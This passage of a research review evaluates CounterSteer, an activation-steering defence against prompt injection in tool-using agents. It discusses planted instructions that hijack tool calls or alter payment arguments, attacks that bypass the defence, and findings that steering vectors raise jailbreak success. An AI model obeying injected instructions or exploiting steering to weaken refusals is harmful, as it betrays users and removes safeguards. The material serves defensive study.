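Suppose h is (3, 4), d is (0, 1) and ασ is 4. Subtracting ασd gives (3, 0), and rescaling that to the original length of 5 gives (5, 0). The edit has removed the component along d while preserving the state's length. But it also changes a harmless token with the state (5, 0), which has no component along d. Subtraction gives (5, −4), and rescaling gives about (3.9, −3.1). The edit used by Yu and colleagues would leave this token unchanged if its component along d was below the average for harmless prompts.

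The doses are large, at 5σ in Llama-3.1-8B and 12σ in Qwen3-30B. CounterSteer edits states only while the model processes its input, though the tokens the model then generates can attend to the edited states. If the input contains no tool output, the model runs as usual.

### A guard against doing nothing

CounterSteer's capability guard rejects a defence that works by making the agent stop acting. If the undefended agent sometimes takes no action on clean input, the defended agent must not do so more often. If the undefended agent never does so, there is no preset limit, and Russinovich reports the defended agent's rate of inaction, which was at most 5.8%. The search for a dose also set a minimum for ordinary performance, between 65% and 90% of the undefended level.

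Two other defences in the study show why the guard matters. A filter that removed most of the agent's tools stopped every attack on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, but the agent kept only 10.9% of its ordinary performance. PIGuard, a text classifier, stopped every attack on GLM-4.5-Air, but it deleted 235 of 352 harmless tool messages. The guard can't detect an agent that acts as often as before but understands less of what it reads, so other tests have to measure comprehension.

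### Results on five models

The held-out tests placed attacks in tool logs and web pages, and AgentDojo added 180 attacks on agents working over several steps. Ordinary performance is the share of attack-free AgentDojo tasks that the defended model completed, relative to the undefended model's share.

| Model | Attack success, held-out tests | Attack success, AgentDojo | Ordinary performance kept |
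|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 59–98% → 0–13.5% | 47.5% → 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 52–100% → 0–17.3% | 48.9% → 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87–96% → 0–3.8% | 23.9% → 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 81% → 1.9% | 22.2% → 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% → 3.8% | 10.0% → 5.0% | 100% |

These are strong results, but the held-out column leaves out some failures. On Llama-3.1-8B, one type of web-page attack always worked without the defence, and Russinovich found no usable dose against it. On GLM-4.5-Air, the defence reduced attack success in a multi-step test only from 94.8% to 78.1%.

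The held-out tests prevented one mistake. During development, a rival version let through 6.3% of one type of web-page attack, compared with 12.6% for the version Russinovich eventually used. On 24 held-out samples, the rival let through 16.7% and the final version let through 4.2%.

The figures for ordinary performance also need qualification. The 94.4% for gpt-oss-20b was 85.2% before a correction for unusual space characters, which the edit sometimes made the model use and which fail AgentDojo's exact string matching. A person would hardly notice these characters, but they might cause problems in other programs. Llama-3.1-8B kept 100% of its baseline, but that baseline was only 13 to 15 of the 56 tasks. GLM-4.5-Air kept 78.8% on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark.

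CounterSteer hurts performance more when the agent has to reason about the edited text. Russinovich placed test questions inside tool output for gpt-oss-20b. Accuracy stayed at 91.2% on school mathematics but fell from 81.0% to 70.2% on multiple-choice questions. Compliance with formatting instructions fell from 67.2% to 52.0%. The drop in compliance is partly intended, because these instructions were inside a tool's output, but the multiple-choice drop is a loss of ability.

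Much of the drop in ordinary task completion seems to come from the size of the push. In an earlier run, two random directions of the same size reduced it by 21.8 and 27.3 percentage points, compared with 14.5 for the fitted direction. Random directions also stopped some attacks. On the data used for fitting, attack success ranged from zero to 47.7% depending on the random direction, so a single random direction is a poor control. On a separate set of attacks, the fitted direction did better than the average of six random ones, but with so few draws the difference wasn't statistically significant.

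Against an attacker that adapted to the defence, the attack success rate fell from 67.3% to 17.5% on gpt-oss-20b and from 73.0% to 18.8% on Qwen3-30B, but only from 37.7% to 30.7% on Llama-3.1-8B. Russinovich ran no adaptive tests on the other two models. In a replay of successful attacks from the LLMail-Inject challenge, 128 of 2,052 worked on gpt-oss-20b without the defence and none worked with it. The count without the defence is low partly because participants had designed the attacks for other models.

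### Altered arguments in legitimate calls

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and a planted sentence gets it to enter the wrong account number. The agent still makes a payment, but the money goes to the attacker. Russinovich calls this parameter manipulation and distinguishes it from tool hijacking, in which the agent calls a tool the attacker chose.

On web pages, CounterSteer cut the success rate of tool hijacking on gpt-oss-20b from 98.1% to zero, and of parameter manipulation from 96.2% to 13.5%. A search over 24 wordings per sample found at least one that worked on 3 of 18 samples for tool hijacking and 13 of 18 for parameter manipulation. Without the defence, parameter manipulation worked on all 18.

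Russinovich used linear probes to find where the model commits to the attacker's value. Probes on the planted text barely beat guessing (AUROC 0.527), and probes between that text and the start of the reply did no better. Probes taken as the model wrote the value reached 0.824 to 0.903. In successful attacks, the model first quoted the planted sentence in its reasoning and then adopted it, typically writing the value about 1,300 characters into its output. By then the instruction was in the model's own text, which CounterSteer doesn't edit.

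This resembles the "just-in-time" encodings in Gemma 3, which could transfer a simple task only from the token just before the answer. The decision may still have been present earlier, and a more complex probe or one at another position might find it. But an auditor who takes a single reading before the agent replies could easily miss this kind of attack.

Editing the model's state while it wrote barely helped. At the largest dose that passed the guard, 4 of 65 attacks succeeded, compared with 5 of 65 when CounterSteer edited only the tool output. The original direction may also depend on how a command is phrased. With CounterSteer, attacks that claimed authority succeeded 65–79% less often, but plainly worded attacks succeeded only 34% less often, so it may remove the claim to authority more effectively than the instruction itself.

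Yu and colleagues report a more encouraging result from an edit at layer 24 of Qwen-2.5-7B. In a test with six tools, it reduced the use of malicious arguments from 88.2% to 12.4%, while accuracy on harmless arguments stayed above 91%. However, CounterSteer also looked effective until a search varied the wording, so their edit would need the same test.

SecAlign, which retrains the model to ignore injected commands, was the only defence in Russinovich's comparison that largely closed the gap. The search succeeded against it on 1 of 18 samples, although SecAlign's training had included the same styles of wording.

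### When the user delegates authority

The other failure occurs when a user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. An attacker who can change the file then benefits from permission the user gave. Russinovich places these cases outside CounterSteer's scope because obeying the file is arguably correct.

They make up 36 of the 180 AgentDojo cases, and they account for every attack that got through on gpt-oss-20b in the main run:

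| Type of case | Without CounterSteer | With CounterSteer |
|---|---|---|
| User delegated authority to the file | 29 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All other cases | 55 of 141 | 0 of 141 |

Russinovich thought of this split after looking at the failures, but sorted the cases using only the users' requests and applied the same rule to every defence.

The defence still halved attack success in the delegated cases, but the same edit also covers the legitimate instructions in the file and may weaken those too. If a user asks an agent to work through a to-do list, the direction doesn't indicate which items the user wrote. Telling them apart requires a record of where each instruction or value came from. Russinovich suggests combining CounterSteer with ROPE, a system that accepts a value for a sensitive argument only if it came from the user or a source the user named, but didn't test the combination.

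### Directions that detect but do not steer

Two directions passed the observational checks but failed the causal test. One, which Russinovich calls a "prohibition" direction, separated held-out attacks cleanly, but steering along it left attack success at 29.9%, compared with 30.3% without steering. Russinovich concludes that the direction encodes the outcome of the decision rather than its cause.

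The other came from role probes, which measure whether a model treats text as coming from the user or from a tool. In gpt-oss-20b, successful attacks looked more like user text than failed ones did, and steering along the role direction changed attack success, so Russinovich included some of that direction in the final edit for that model. In Qwen3-30B, steering along the same kind of direction at a matched dose had no effect. The role reading also failed to predict which attacks would succeed on Qwen, which makes this a weaker example of detection without control.

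The direction fitted where the model writes an altered argument is arguably a third case, since the decision was readable there but steering didn't help. Conversely, an auditor who kept only the most reliable readouts would have discarded GLM-4.5-Air's direction, which passed the causal test and worked in deployment even though its reliability at the screening stage was 0.31–0.33, below the 0.70 guideline.

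The layer at which an edit is made also matters. When Yu and colleagues swapped the component along their role direction, the model's choice of tool changed only if the swap was made in later layers. When they swapped everything except that component at those layers, the choice changed in only 4–7% of cases, which is good evidence that the role component itself influences the choice there. A probe score alone could not have identified the right layers.

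Steering along a probe's own direction does sometimes change the model's behavior. *ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks that hide instructions in the images, video or audio given to multimodal models. Its linear probes distinguished following the user from following the attacker almost perfectly in most layers, but steering along their weights had a clear effect mainly in layers 8 to 18. Steering could reduce obedience to the attacker to zero, though it often made the model somewhat worse at the user's task.

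Lu and colleagues created the probes' training data by adding either the user's expected answer or the attacker's to the prompt and recording the model's state at the last token. A probe could succeed by recognising which answer the model had just read, which makes the probes' accuracy less impressive. The steering results are better evidence that the direction affects which instruction the model follows.

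### Steering only when a probe fires

Many defences act only when they detect a problem, so they interfere less with ordinary work. Lu and colleagues' full system, ARGUS, steers only after detecting an injection and then checks whether the defence worked. Conditional Activation Steering (CAST) takes a similar approach to harmful requests. *PatchBench* (2026) describes CAST as comparing the model's state with a direction learned from safe and unsafe prompts, then adding a refusal vector in later layers if the match is strong enough. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) includes a version that adds the refusal vector whenever a linear probe's score exceeds 0.3.

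Dong and colleagues compared their probe-triggered warning with giving the same warning at every step. All six models completed more ordinary tasks with the triggered warning, while attack success differed by less than one percentage point. For example, gpt-oss-20b completed 66.8% of ordinary tasks with the triggered warning and 56.0% with the constant one, and 7.0% of attacks succeeded in both cases.

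Russinovich built a version of this defence and compared it with CounterSteer. The CounterSteer figures for gpt-oss-20b come from a repeat run, so they differ slightly from those in the main results.

| Measure | CounterSteer, gpt-oss-20b | Triggered warning, gpt-oss-20b | CounterSteer, Qwen3-30B | Triggered warning, Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, AgentDojo | 9.1% | 6.2% | 7.2% | 10.0% |
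| Attack success, adaptive attacker | 17.5% | 14.3% | 18.8% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary performance kept | 90.6% | 78.0% | 94.1% | 100% |

Neither approach is better in every case. Russinovich argues against a trigger mainly because an attacker can try to avoid setting it off. Under adaptive attack, however, the probe often fired but the model followed the attacker's instructions despite the warning. A more direct test of the trigger would apply CounterSteer's edit only when a probe fires and compare that with editing every tool output.

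### When steering weakens refusal

An edit can also affect behaviour that nobody meant to change. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers built vectors for traits such as self-awareness, openness and flattery by taking the difference between average activations for opposite answers to multiple-choice questions. None of the vectors was meant to affect refusal. They then gave the steered models harmful requests, with and without two simple jailbreak templates.

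Depending on the vector, steering raised jailbreak success by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, harmful requests succeeded 4% of the time without steering or a jailbreak. Steering towards self-awareness raised this to 42%, and adding a simple jailbreak raised it to 80%. The 42% is extreme, because steering without a jailbreak usually changed the rate by less than 15 points. Part of the 80% must come from the jailbreak itself, because no vector raised a jailbreak's success rate by more than 57 points compared with the same jailbreak without steering.

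A trait's name was a poor guide to its effect on jailbreaks. For example, steering towards coordinating with other AIs made jailbreaks less successful. The vector's similarity to the refusal direction was a better predictor. In five of the six models, vectors that pointed away from refusal made jailbreaks more successful, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. The smallest model showed no clear relationship.

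Li and colleagues then removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction. If this overlap caused the whole problem, the effect on jailbreaks should have almost disappeared, but in the five larger models it shrank by only about 15–25% on average. Refusal may depend on several directions, or later layers may restore the removed part. Removing the overlap is therefore of limited use in preventing the side effect, even though the overlap predicts it very well.

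*Steering Externalities* (2026) found the same problem with vectors meant to make models more compliant, which left every tested model more vulnerable on a set of 400 harmful requests. This is less surprising than the effect of steering towards self-awareness, because greater compliance could easily extend to harmful requests.

CounterSteer is partly protected against these side effects because it edits only tool output, whereas Li and colleagues steered the whole prompt. A harmful request in a conversation without tools therefore reaches an unmodified model. If the edit made an agent refuse too many ordinary tasks, the capability guard and the tests of ordinary performance should detect it.

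None of Russinovich's checks would detect an agent that had become more willing to help with harmful requests. The guard limits only increases in inaction, and the causal test measures whether the agent obeys planted commands, not whether it refuses harmful requests from the user. The edit could affect the agent's next refusal because the tokens it generates after reading a tool's output can draw on the edited states.

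Russinovich reports no jailbreak tests and no comparison between CounterSteer's directions and the refusal direction. The comparison would be quick, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that low similarity would not rule out a side effect on refusals. A better test would put a harmless tool output in the conversation, follow it with harmful requests from the user, and compare refusal rates with and without the edit.
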